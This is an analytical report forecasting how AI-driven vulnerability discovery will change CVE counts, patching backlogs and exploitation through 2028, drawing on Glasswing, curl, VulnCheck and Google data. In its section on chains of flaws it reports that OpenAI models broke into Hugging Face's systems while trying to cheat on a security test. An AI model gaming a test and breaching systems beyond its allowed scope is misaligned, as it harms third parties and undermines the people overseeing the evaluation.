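One serious flaw in curl took 29 days to go from report to publication, even though everyone involved hurried. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's new scanning service for open-source projects and reported it on 15 September 2026. Curl's security team confirmed it within hours and cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six, as Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explains in *A UAF turned RCE*. The team released the fixed version and published the details on 14 October. The same release fixed 21 less serious flaws, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

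| Step | Who does it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finding and remove duplicates | The finder, or a security firm that the finder hires | Depends on the queue |
| Assess the private report | The software's maintainers | At curl, three or four people spend 30 minutes to three hours each |
| Write and test a fix | The maintainers, sometimes starting from the finder's patch | About two weeks on average for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview |
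| Release the fixed version | The maintainers | Usually up to eight weeks at curl |
| Publish the CVE entry | The project itself if it is a CNA, otherwise another CNA | On release day at curl |

The two-week average comes from Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The average probably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

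Finders usually keep a flaw's details secret during this process. By convention, they publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the maintainers produce one within those 90 days. The details of a flaw patched on day 80 might therefore stay private until about day 125.

Duplicates add to the number of findings but not to the number of CVEs, and removing them takes work at several stages. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that it had reported many flaws to maintainers more than once. Different searchers also find the same flaws. For example, VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

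### Where Glasswing's findings are waiting

Anthropic publishes a dashboard of findings from its own scans of open-source software. The table compares the November totals with the May figures that Openwall (2026) recorded and the late-August figures in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
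| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| CVE numbers and GitHub advisories | 88 | 462 | 733 |

In November, 87% of the findings had not yet been reported to maintainers, which accounts for most of the gap between findings and published vulnerabilities. Six outside security firms check findings for Anthropic by reproducing each one, judging its severity and writing a report. They had confirmed 6,009 findings but sent only 1,862 to maintainers. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because of limited capacity. It sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without this outside check.

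The next delay is patching. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them. They patched about 100 a month between May and late August and slightly fewer after that, although new findings rose from about 1,000 a month to more than 5,000. The true number of patches is probably higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

In June, Schneier called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. Many of the 90-day periods were still running then, but that no longer explains the gap between reports and patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports would have gone more than five months without a patch. Some may not have needed one, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the early reports without checking them, and those probably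 included false alarms and duplicates.

Some flaws never get a CVE number, even after a fix. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and of the 733 identifiers on its dashboard, 503 are GitHub advisories and 230 are CVE numbers. Several findings with the same cause can also share one CVE number, while one finding in the encryption library wolfSSL appears under two.

VulnCheck counts 442 CVEs, more than Anthropic's 230, probably because VulnCheck searches more sources. Anthropic's records have been incomplete before. In June its public ledger listed CVE numbers for only 14 findings, although VulnCheck found that others had them.

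### Why false alarms are hard to avoid

Because serious flaws are rare, even a model that seldom makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one function in 1,000 contains a flaw, and a model catches 90% of the flawed functions but wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. In a program with 100,000 functions, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 999, so it is right about 8% of the time. In general:

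share of flags that are right = c × p / (c × p + w × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of functions that are flawed, c is the share of flawed functions that the model catches, and w is the share of sound functions that it wrongly flags.

| Flawed functions | Share caught | Sound functions wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9% |
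| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 8% |

Catching every flaw would barely raise the share of the model's flags that are correct, but reducing the share of sound code it wrongly flags to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. If other people had already removed nine tenths of the flaws, only 8% of the improved model's flags would be correct. False alarms should therefore make up a larger share of flags in heavily searched programs unless models keep getting better at ruling out sound code.

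The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. If one function in 1,000 is flawed and a model catches 90% of the flaws, it can match that rate only if it wrongly flags no more than about one sound function in 18,000. Such a low error rate is plausible for an agent that tests each suspicion by running the program.

Maintainers can still decide that most of what such an agent reports aren't vulnerabilities. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. The change recommended in the remaining report would have created the flaw that the report described. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, close to the outside firms' 94.2%, but only 11% identified a vulnerability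 by curl's standards.

The two percentages also measure different things. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. The 37,966 findings would eventually lead to about 4,200 CVEs at a rate of 11%, or nearly 36,000 at 94.2%. The true number is probably well below 36,000. Curl is a poor basis for the lower estimate, because people have searched it unusually thoroughly and its team has recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

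Garrity doubted Anthropic's validity rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence than it seems, since Anthropic says a finding can also appear as withdrawn when somebody edits its details and gives it a new entry.

### Have reports to maintainers improved?

The share of public reports to curl that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025, as people sent in large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. By April, the valid share was back to 15% or 16%, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

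This improvement still left the maintainers with more work. For every 100 reports they received in 2025, about five identified vulnerabilities. In the same length of time in spring 2026, they would have received 200 reports, about 30 of which identified vulnerabilities. The number of other reports would therefore have risen from about 95 to about 170. Many of those 170 were still useful, because about 43% of all reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs.

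Stenberg estimates that three or four people each spend 30 minutes to three hours checking a report, which adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. The team therefore spends 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability when 5% of reports are valid, and 10 to 80 hours when 15% are.

Ending the payments probably removed some bad reports, but better models seem to be the main reason for the improvement. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that every recent report to curl involved AI.

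Other organisations have had mixed results. At a meeting in July, people who handle vulnerability reports told the CVE Program (2026) that obviously bad reports were becoming rarer, but that polished reports could still be wrong. A polished but wrong report can take longer to reject than an obviously bad one, so checking won't necessarily get easier even if a larger share of reports are valid.

### How delay and limited capacity affect a forecast

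Suppose confirmed vulnerabilities double every four months, and each takes exactly six months to reach the catalogue. This month's publications then equal the confirmations of six months ago:

publications / confirmations = 2^(−delay / doubling time) = 2^(−6/4) ≈ 0.35

If people confirm 1,000 vulnerabilities this month, the catalogue gains about 350 in the same month. Publications also double every four months, but they lag confirmations by six months. If confirmations then stop growing, publications will keep rising for another six months and nearly triple, even if no better model appears. A forecaster who treats the 35% as the share of vulnerabilities that ever get published will therefore forecast far too few publications.

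Limited capacity, by contrast, caps the number of vulnerabilities published. If people confirm 1,000 vulnerabilities a month but can fix and publish only 600, publications stay at 600 a month and the queue grows by 400. After a year it contains 4,800 vulnerabilities, or eight months of work. Doubling the number of discoveries would only make the queue grow faster. Publications would increase only with more capacity, such as more staff to fix and publish vulnerabilities.

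Waiting times can help tell these effects apart, because a fixed delay makes every vulnerability wait six months, while a shortage of capacity makes the wait grow each month. Glasswing's open-source results look more like a shortage of capacity, because patches stayed at roughly 100 a month while findings and reports increased. The catalogue as a whole grew fourfold between January and November, so many other organisations must have handled more.

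Curl's releases also show how maintainers' capacity can change the CVE count. Stenberg (2026) reports that the project published a record 18 CVEs with its June release, then ten with the next release and 22 in October. The maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports during July to rest. Someone looking only at the counts might have taken the dip as a sign that curl was running out of bugs.

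### Signs of strain

More than 700 people registered for the CVE Program's July meeting. Some participants said the number of reports they received had grown at least tenfold. They described burnout, missed deadlines for fixes, and backlogs in publishing CVEs and adding details to them. These accounts are good evidence that the problem is common, but they don't show how much it reduces the CVE count, because the people who answered had chosen to attend and the meeting notes don't give the size of any backlog.

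NIST's delays make severity statistics less complete, but they come after publication, so they don't lower the number of published CVEs. Delays at CNAs do lower it. Daniel Larson of CISA told the meeting that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign a CVE number, and that overloaded software makers may struggle to confirm reports in time.

FIRST has observed that software makers' release schedules haven't changed to match the number of new findings. Exceptions include curl, which shortened one cycle, and Mozilla, which has released Firefox versions more often since September. A company that keeps its monthly schedule has to put more fixes into each release, as Microsoft did with its 622 fixes in July. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group, notes that companies designed these schedules before AI began finding so many flaws.

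Large releases are also hard on customers, who have to test the fixes before installing them. The Stack reports that some Dell customers had trouble with Microsoft's July update immediately, and that Microsoft stopped offering it for the affected machines until it understood the problem. Waiting to install fixes is also risky, because the first attacks may come only hours after a flaw is announced, as Axios reports in *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

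Customers' problems come after publication, so they don't directly reduce the CVE count. They could reduce it indirectly if software makers respond by testing fixes for longer or spreading them over more months.

The US government has set up a clearing house for AI-found vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle, which began accepting reports in July. Reports arrive through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's existing system for coordinating disclosure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the government has said very little about how the clearing house will work, and that its funding and leadership are among the challenges. Security expert Alex Stamos argued that the government should restore CISA's staff instead of building something new. A clearing house could save work by spotting duplicates, but maintainers would still have to write and release the fixes.

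### Can AI speed up the repairs?

AI can help with patching when a company controls both the code and the release. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This rate of about 700 a week is roughly 30 times the rate at which maintainers have been patching Glasswing's open-source findings. Anthropic says the businesses were faster largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to coordinate with volunteers.

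However, this may add few CVEs. A flaw in software that a company uses only internally should not get a CVE number, so the catalogue could omit most of the fastest repairs. Those repairs would make the company safer without changing the CVE count, which is the figure most forecasters track.

The quality of AI-written fixes varies. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE Program's meeting that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a test with much worse results, in which the software company 1Password found that 53.9% of the patches failed and that some of those introduced a new vulnerability. Only about one attempt in four fixed the flaw without changing how the application behaved.

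Both results could be right. Engineers may accept a fix that would fail a stricter test, and a company with good automated tests can catch more mistakes before anyone reviews the code. In 1Password's test, each attempt cost less than $3, so a good patch would cost about $12 in model usage. Paying an engineer to work out which of the four patches is good would cost more.

AI may help more with the other steps. Participants at the July meeting said it saved time on reproducing flaws, writing CVE descriptions and translating messages between finders and software makers. Reports to curl now often include a working demonstration, which used to be one of the hardest parts to produce. Researchers generally told the CVE Program that automation had helped them, but open-source maintainers tended to report little reduction in manual work. If that difference persists through 2027, findings in volunteer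 projects will keep growing faster than published CVEs. In that case, large companies with their own engineers and testing systems will also publish a growing share of the catalogue.

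## Will the vulnerabilities found be serious ones?

Many of the vulnerabilities that AI finds through 2028 will have high severity scores, but attackers will probably use only a small share of them. "Serious" can mean that a vulnerability has a high CVSS score, that attackers are likely to use it, or that it does damage. In 2026 the number of vulnerabilities with high scores grew faster than the CVE catalogue. Known exploitation grew more slowly, and there is no good monthly count of damage.

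### More high scores

Epoch AI separately counts high and critical CVEs from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux kernel project, to exclude less reliable sources. Epoch AI (2026) found about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490, so July's count was about five times as high. Epoch AI first put that record at about 440, but CNAs keep adding and correcting scores after publication. The correction lowers June's count from 3.5 to 3.2 times the record, and later corrections could change the 2026 figures too.

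Epoch AI also has severity figures for the whole catalogue, which run to 20 November.

| Period | High or critical CVEs | Share of all CVEs | Critical CVEs | Share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 1,634 | 41% | 332 | 8% |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 45% | 557 | 10% |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 53% | 928 | 12% |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 58% | 1,814 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 7,749 | 52% | 1,557 | 10% |
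| October 2026 | 8,491 | 50% | 1,610 | 9% |
| 1–20 November 2026 | 5,986 | 50% | 1,054 | 9% |

Most of the increase in high and critical CVEs came from the catalogue growing. If their share had stayed at 41%, October would still have had about 7,000 of them.

Average severity rose until August and then fell. There were 11% fewer critical CVEs in October than in August, although the catalogue added 39% more entries. The late-2026 shares, about 50% high or critical and 9% critical, are a safer starting point for a forecast than the summer trend, which would have put critical flaws at well over 15% of the catalogue by now if it had continued.

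### Better searching, different targets or different scores?

Google's analysts found a clearer difference between AI-found flaws and others. Half of the flaws they identified as probably found by AI allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The figure for other CVEs was 26% (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

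The analysts also gave each flaw their own risk rating, separate from its CVSS score. They rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low risk, compared with 28% medium and 69% low for the others. About 3% of each group was rated above medium. By this measure, AI's findings include a smaller share of low-risk flaws than people's do, but not a larger share of the most dangerous ones.

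Google thinks the difference arises largely because researchers often point their agents at critical infrastructure. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of flaws in server software and 20% of flaws in other software allow remote code execution, no matter who finds them. If 75% of AI-found flaws are in server software, then 50% of all AI-found flaws will allow remote code execution. If only 15% of flaws found without AI are in server software, the figure for that group will be 26%. These results match Google's two percentages, even though AI in this example is no better than people at finding dangerous flaws.

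Comparing AI-found flaws with others in the same program would help separate the two explanations. Public credits may also exaggerate the difference, because a researcher has more reason to advertise an AI discovery when the flaw is impressive. If the choice of targets explains most of the difference, the severity of AI-found flaws should fall as people turn to obscure software that nobody has searched.

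Scoring practices also affect the counts. Oracle gave the Java flaw of November 2026 a score of 8.1 (high). Calif, the security firm that found it, gave it 9.2 (critical), according to *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026). Epoch AI uses the CNA's own score where there is one, so its severity figures can change when some CNAs start publishing more. Microsoft and Oracle together fixed 2,071 flaws in July, enough for their scoring practices to affect the figures. NIST's decision in April to score fewer entries should have little effect on Epoch AI's figures, which don't rely on NIST's scores.

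Changes in scoring alone can't explain the fivefold rise in the number of high and critical CVEs, because the total number of CVEs grew about fourfold. They could explain much of the rise in the share rated high or critical, from 41% to 50%.

### How many do attackers use?

The best study of exploitation so far is *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which covers the first half of 2026. Garrity compared the 1,061 flaws publicly credited to AI with VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers had used 14 of the AI-credited flaws, or 1.3% (95% interval about 0.8% to 2.2%). Among Anthropic's 126 published CVEs, they had used one, or 0.8% (95% interval 0.1% to 4.4%).

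Garrity concludes that attackers use AI-found flaws about as often as others, because the rate for the whole catalogue was 1.4%. But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% is the 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in that half-year, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Many of the 495 had been in the catalogue for months or years. Of the CVEs published in that half-year, attackers used about 200, or 0.6%, within 31 days.

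Attackers may therefore be using AI-found flaws up to twice as often as other new ones. This comparison is also imperfect, because some of the AI-found flaws had been public for much longer than 31 days. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) adds that the largest AI search programmes started only in April and May, so attackers had little time to use the flaws those programmes found.

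The number of newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number of CVEs rose 45%. The ratio of exploited flaws to published CVEs had already fallen from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*.

### Why Google's count grew faster

Google's findings are more worrying. Its analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, Greig reports. The monthly average rose 67%, from 10.6 to 17.6. By Epoch AI's count, the catalogue added an average of 79% more vulnerabilities a month in those eight months than in 2025, so the number exploited grew almost as fast as the number catalogued.

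The figures differ partly because Google's include July and August, when the catalogue was growing quickly, while VulnCheck's stop in June. The two also seem to treat old flaws differently. VulnCheck adds a flaw, however old, when evidence of exploitation first appears, while Greig describes Google's total as flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period.

Their sources differ as well. In VulnCheck's data, 79 organisations were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw, and the WordPress security firm Patchstack was first most often. A third of the 495 flaws were in content management systems such as WordPress and its plugins. Google Threat Intelligence Group bases its annual count of zero-days on its own research and public reports it considers reliable, and acknowledges that it may miss some cases. If it used similar sources here, its count probably includes more attacks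 on large organisations and fewer on small websites.

No list of exploited vulnerabilities is complete. For the first half of 2026, CISA listed 82 and the security firm Flashpoint listed 239, according to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*. VulnCheck listed 495. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, and attackers used 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities against them. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. A forecast of "exploited vulnerabilities" could therefore be wrong by a factor of six if it is checked against a different list from the one it was based on.

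### Is the extra volume harmless?

In the May update to FIRST's forecast, Gamblin argued that the growing CVE catalogue was adding almost no urgent work. The analysis treated a CVE as "actionable" if it was in CISA's KEV catalogue or had an EPSS score above 10%. It predicted that GitHub and VulnCheck would publish 10,800 CVEs between May and December, of which only 69 (0.6%) would be actionable.

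VulnCheck's data supports this for the spring. Attackers used about 200 new CVEs within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024 over comparable periods. The number of new flaws exploited stayed flat even though the CVE catalogue was growing.

The later evidence is less reassuring. Google's count of exploited flaws rose substantially by August, and the monthly number of high and critical CVEs more than tripled between April and October. Gamblin's prediction also covered only two CNAs, which were assigning CVE IDs to old flaws in open-source libraries. Much of the later growth came from companies such as Oracle and Microsoft, whose products are more attractive to attackers.

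The 10% threshold can also hide risk. If each of the 10,800 CVEs had a 0.5% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, none would count as actionable on its EPSS score, but attackers would still exploit about 54 of them on average. Forecasters therefore have to add up the probabilities, even though a security team can reasonably ignore any one of these flaws.

### A constant share or a constant number?

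To forecast exploitation, we need to assume how it changes as the number of CVEs grows. If attackers exploit a constant share of CVEs, twice as many CVEs means twice as many exploited flaws. This would make sense if each new flaw were a new opportunity and attackers had enough time and skill to use them all.

If attackers instead exploit a constant number of vulnerabilities, doubling the number of CVEs halves the share exploited. This would make sense if the number of attackers limited exploitation, since a criminal group that already has ten ways into company networks may have little use for an eleventh.

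A single formula covers both cases and everything between them:

growth in exploited flaws = (growth in CVEs)^b

Here b is 1 if the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited stays constant, and 0 if the number exploited stays constant. VulnCheck's figures (1.10 and 1.45) give a b of about 0.26. Google's count of exploited flaws and Epoch AI's count of CVEs (1.67 and 1.79) together give about 0.88.

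Chance alone probably doesn't explain this disagreement. If we treat each exploited flaw as an independent event, the 95% interval for VulnCheck's 10% rise runs from a 3% fall to a 25% rise, and the interval for Google's 67% rise runs from 31% to 112%. Only VulnCheck's interval is consistent with a constant number, and only Google's includes the 45% rise that a constant share would require.

The evidence therefore supports a value between the two, since VulnCheck's list is larger but Google's covers more of the surge. A central value of 0.5 is reasonable, with a range from 0.25 to 0.9, though this is a judgement based on only two comparisons.

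VulnCheck's count for the second half of 2026 will be a useful test. The catalogue will probably gain about 2.5 times as many CVEs in that period as in the first half. The table starts from VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws and its 1.4% ratio.

| Value of b | Exploited flaws if CVEs double | Exploited share if CVEs double | Prediction for the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant number) | No change | 0.7% | 495 |
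| 0.25 | 1.2 times as many | 0.8% | 620 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 1.0% | 790 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times as many | 1.3% | 1,140 |
| 1 (constant share) | Twice as many | 1.4% | 1,250 |

A count below 600 would suggest that attackers are still limited by their own capacity. A count above 1,100 would suggest that exploitation is keeping up with discovery, unless VulnCheck also added many new sources.

A better forecast might count only flaws in the software that attackers prefer. Google found that 14% of exploited flaws were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network, and VulnCheck's figure for edge devices was almost the same. b should stay low if AI mostly finds flaws in libraries that attackers rarely target, and rise if AI finds more flaws in firewalls and website software.

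### Delay, faster attacks and chains of flaws

Garrity warns that exploitation often begins months or years after publication, so the low ratio for 2026 may be temporary. Half of VulnCheck's exploited flaws had been public for more than 80 days. As a rough estimate, if half of all exploitation came from CVEs published before the period began, a 45% rise in new CVEs would at first raise exploitation by only about 22%, even if the share of CVEs that are exploited stayed constant. Exploitation actually rose by 10%, so delay explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

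Attackers may also be getting faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Some of this fall would happen even if attackers were no faster, because a fast-growing catalogue contains more recently published flaws. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

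Google's figures suggest that attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws that already have a patch. Exploited zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with 22 in August alone, while flaws exploited only after a patch was available rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. A patch shows where the mistake was, and Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program.

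An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human help. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more joined in within a week. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it in a mass attack. By November, Google had seen attackers use teams of AI agents to speed up their intrusions (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

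Most organisations patch much more slowly than this. Verizon's 2026 study of more than 22,000 breaches found a median patching time of 43 days, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. An organisation that took 43 days to patch the BeyondTrust flaw would have been exposed for more than five weeks after the first attacks. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier.

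The same study provides some of the best evidence on actual harm. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, up from about 20%. Most of those breaches probably happened before the 2026 surge, so the increase can't be used to measure the surge's effect. It does show that damage can grow without a matching rise in the number of exploited flaws, because attackers can use one unpatched flaw against thousands of organisations.

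Attackers can also combine flaws. CVSS rates each flaw separately, so its scores poorly reflect the severity of such combinations. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. According to Epoch AI, the models chained together at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems.

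The number of ways to combine flaws grows faster than the number of flaws. A system with 10 minor flaws has 45 possible pairs, and one with 20 has 190. Most pairs are useless to an attacker, but testing them is repetitive work that AI agents do well. If chaining minor flaws together becomes common, a forecast that counts only high and critical CVEs will understate the danger.

### Rare flaws in software that everyone uses

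Averages are a poor guide to the flaws that could do the most damage. With the help of AI, Calif found two critical flaws in the programming language PHP, together called PHP2Shell. They added two entries to a catalogue that gained about 17,000 in October 2026. But PHP runs a large share of websites, and the flaws set off emergency patching worldwide (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*).

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came on 17 October, four days before the patches. By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Japanese banks went offline anyway (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). A flaw can therefore cause serious disruption before anyone is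 known to have broken in.

Four days later there was no sign of successful mass exploitation. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, but their setup made the attack easier. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls. The harm is serious for the victims but far smaller than many people had feared.

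The Java flaw, known as Java4Shell, has done less damage so far. Calif says Java runs at 90% of Fortune 500 companies. A Calif researcher used AI to find the flaw in an hour and had a working exploit two hours later, spending under $200 on model usage, according to *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026). Oracle released a fix on 17 November in an update covering 652 flaws.

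Two days later, people were trying to exploit it, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack, according to *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026). The security firm CrowdSec used about 16,000 machines to monitor for the attack in late November and recorded one matching request in five days, from an address it considers safe. CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) also reports that the flaw affects only newer versions of Java on certain processors, and that CISA had not added it to the KEV catalogue by 27 November.

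These flaws did limited damage because both were hard to exploit reliably, and because Calif withheld its exploits for particular Java products to give people time to update. Attackers who find the next such flaw first won't give people that time. They might have had the chance to find the Java flaw first, because a user had publicly reported unexplained crashes with the same cause on 9 June, more than five months before the fix.

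A forecaster should therefore estimate the risk from widespread flaws separately:

P(at least one mass attack) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here n is the number of such flaws that people find, and p is the chance that a given flaw leads to a mass attack. If p is 10%, the chance of at least one mass attack is 47% with six flaws, 72% with 12 and 92% with 24. The 10% is invented. The formula also assumes that the flaws are independent, although a new attack tool could raise the odds for all of them at once.

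CrowdSec lists a similar flaw in the programming language Ruby, also from November, so three such cases became known within about a month, which is too short a period to establish a yearly rate. But if AI makes these discoveries more common, the chance of a mass attack could rise sharply while the exploited share of all CVEs keeps falling.

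## How can the signals be combined into a projection for 2027 and 2028?

A model that includes the limits on searching, discovery and repair gives about 25,000 published CVEs for December 2027, compared with 17,223 in November 2026. Its middle estimate for December 2028 is 26,000, with a much wider plausible range. Simply extending the curve gives between 11,000 and 275,000 for December 2027, depending on the counter, the period and the shape of the curve.

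### What happens if the curve continues?

Google's analysts counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, as Greig reports. The count grew 2.13-fold in seven months, so the doubling time is 7 / log2(2.13), or 6.4 months. December 2027 is 16 months after August 2026, and three simple assumptions give very different answers:

- **Exponential growth:** 10,740 × 2^(16/6.4) ≈ 60,000
- **A straight line:** 10,740 + 16 × (10,740 − 5,045) / 7 ≈ 24,000
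- **No further growth:** about 11,000

The table shows the same calculation with Epoch AI's monthly series, which runs to November. The last row uses the number of CVEs per weekday in October and November.

| Data used | Doubling time in months | Exponential, December 2027 | Straight line | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, January to August | 6.4 | 60,000 | 24,000 | 11,000 |
| Epoch AI, January to August | 4.6 | 136,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 |
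| Epoch AI, April to September | 3.6 | 275,000 | 43,000 | 15,000 |
| Epoch AI, January to November | 5.0 | 105,000 | 34,000 | 17,000 |
| Epoch AI, October to November | 11.7 | 37,000 | 30,000 | 17,000 |

The exponential forecasts differ by a factor of more than seven, and the straight-line forecasts by a factor of less than two. The forecasts also depend on the fitting method. The January to November row uses only the first and last months, and fitting a curve to all eleven months raises its exponential forecast from 105,000 to 139,000.

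Exponential growth also quickly becomes implausible. At a doubling time of five months, the catalogue would add about 560,000 entries in December 2028 alone. It published 304,028 from 2018 to October 2026, according to *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026).

Cautious extrapolation can fail too. In late September 2026, CISA reported that the catalogue had gained more than 67,000 entries that year and that experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. That projection implied about 8,800 new entries a month for the rest of the year, although September was on track for almost 15,000. The year's total passed 96,000 before the middle of November.

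### A model with limits

The alternative is to follow vulnerabilities from search to publication and ask what limits each step. Here, "confirmed" also means eligible for a CVE number.

confirmed = the smaller of (spending / cost per confirmed vulnerability) and (6% × reachable stock)

AI-assisted CVEs = the smaller of (vulnerabilities confirmed three months ago + queue) and processing capacity

all CVEs = AI-assisted CVEs + other CVEs

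The reachable stock is the part of the bug stock that current models can find. The queue contains vulnerabilities that were ready to publish but had to wait because maintainers and CNAs were busy.

The model needs starting values for December 2026:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted CVEs | 11,000 a month | Estimate from the growth of the catalogue |
| Other CVEs | 6,000 a month | The rest of November's total, rounded |
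| Delay from confirmation to publication | 3 months | Fix times at the Zero Day Initiative |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 15,000 a month | AI-assisted CVEs, adjusted for the delay |
| Cost of each | $400 for runs, $1,000 for checking | Assumption, from the earlier invented example |
| Spending | $21 million a month | 15,000 × $1,400 |
| Most of the stock that searchers can find in a month | 6% | Assumption |
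| Flaws that become reachable each month | 1% of the starting stock | Assumption |
| Processing capacity for AI-assisted CVEs | 12,000 a month | Assumption, slightly above the current rate |
| Share of CVEs rated high or critical | 50% | Recent months |

The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Chrome is faster, at 36 to 45 days in 2026.

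Publications lag confirmations, so confirmations must already be above 11,000 a month. If they have been doubling every five months, they are at 11,000 × 2^(3/5), or 16,700. If they have been doubling only every 11.7 months, they are at 13,100. The starting value of 15,000 is between the two.

For run costs, the model borrows a rate from Lbath and colleagues, who project that the cost of a finding will eventually fall 4.7-fold a year. They take that rate from Epoch AI's measurements of the price of a fixed level of AI performance. The model applies it only to the $400 for runs and leaves the $1,000 for checking unchanged. December's publications depend on September's confirmations, so the relevant costs are:

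September 2027: $1,000 + $400 / 4.7^(9/12) = $1,125

September 2028: $1,000 + $400 / 4.7^(21/12) = $1,027

Assuming that 50% of entries have high or critical severity scores fits the latest data. In November, the share was 46% of all entries, but 9% had no score yet, and among scored entries it was 51%. Lbath and colleagues found a share of 56% among scored entries from July to October. A reasonable range is therefore 41% (the average for 2025) to 56%.

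### Choosing the ranges

Three inputs can change a great deal in two years, and the scenarios differ only in these.

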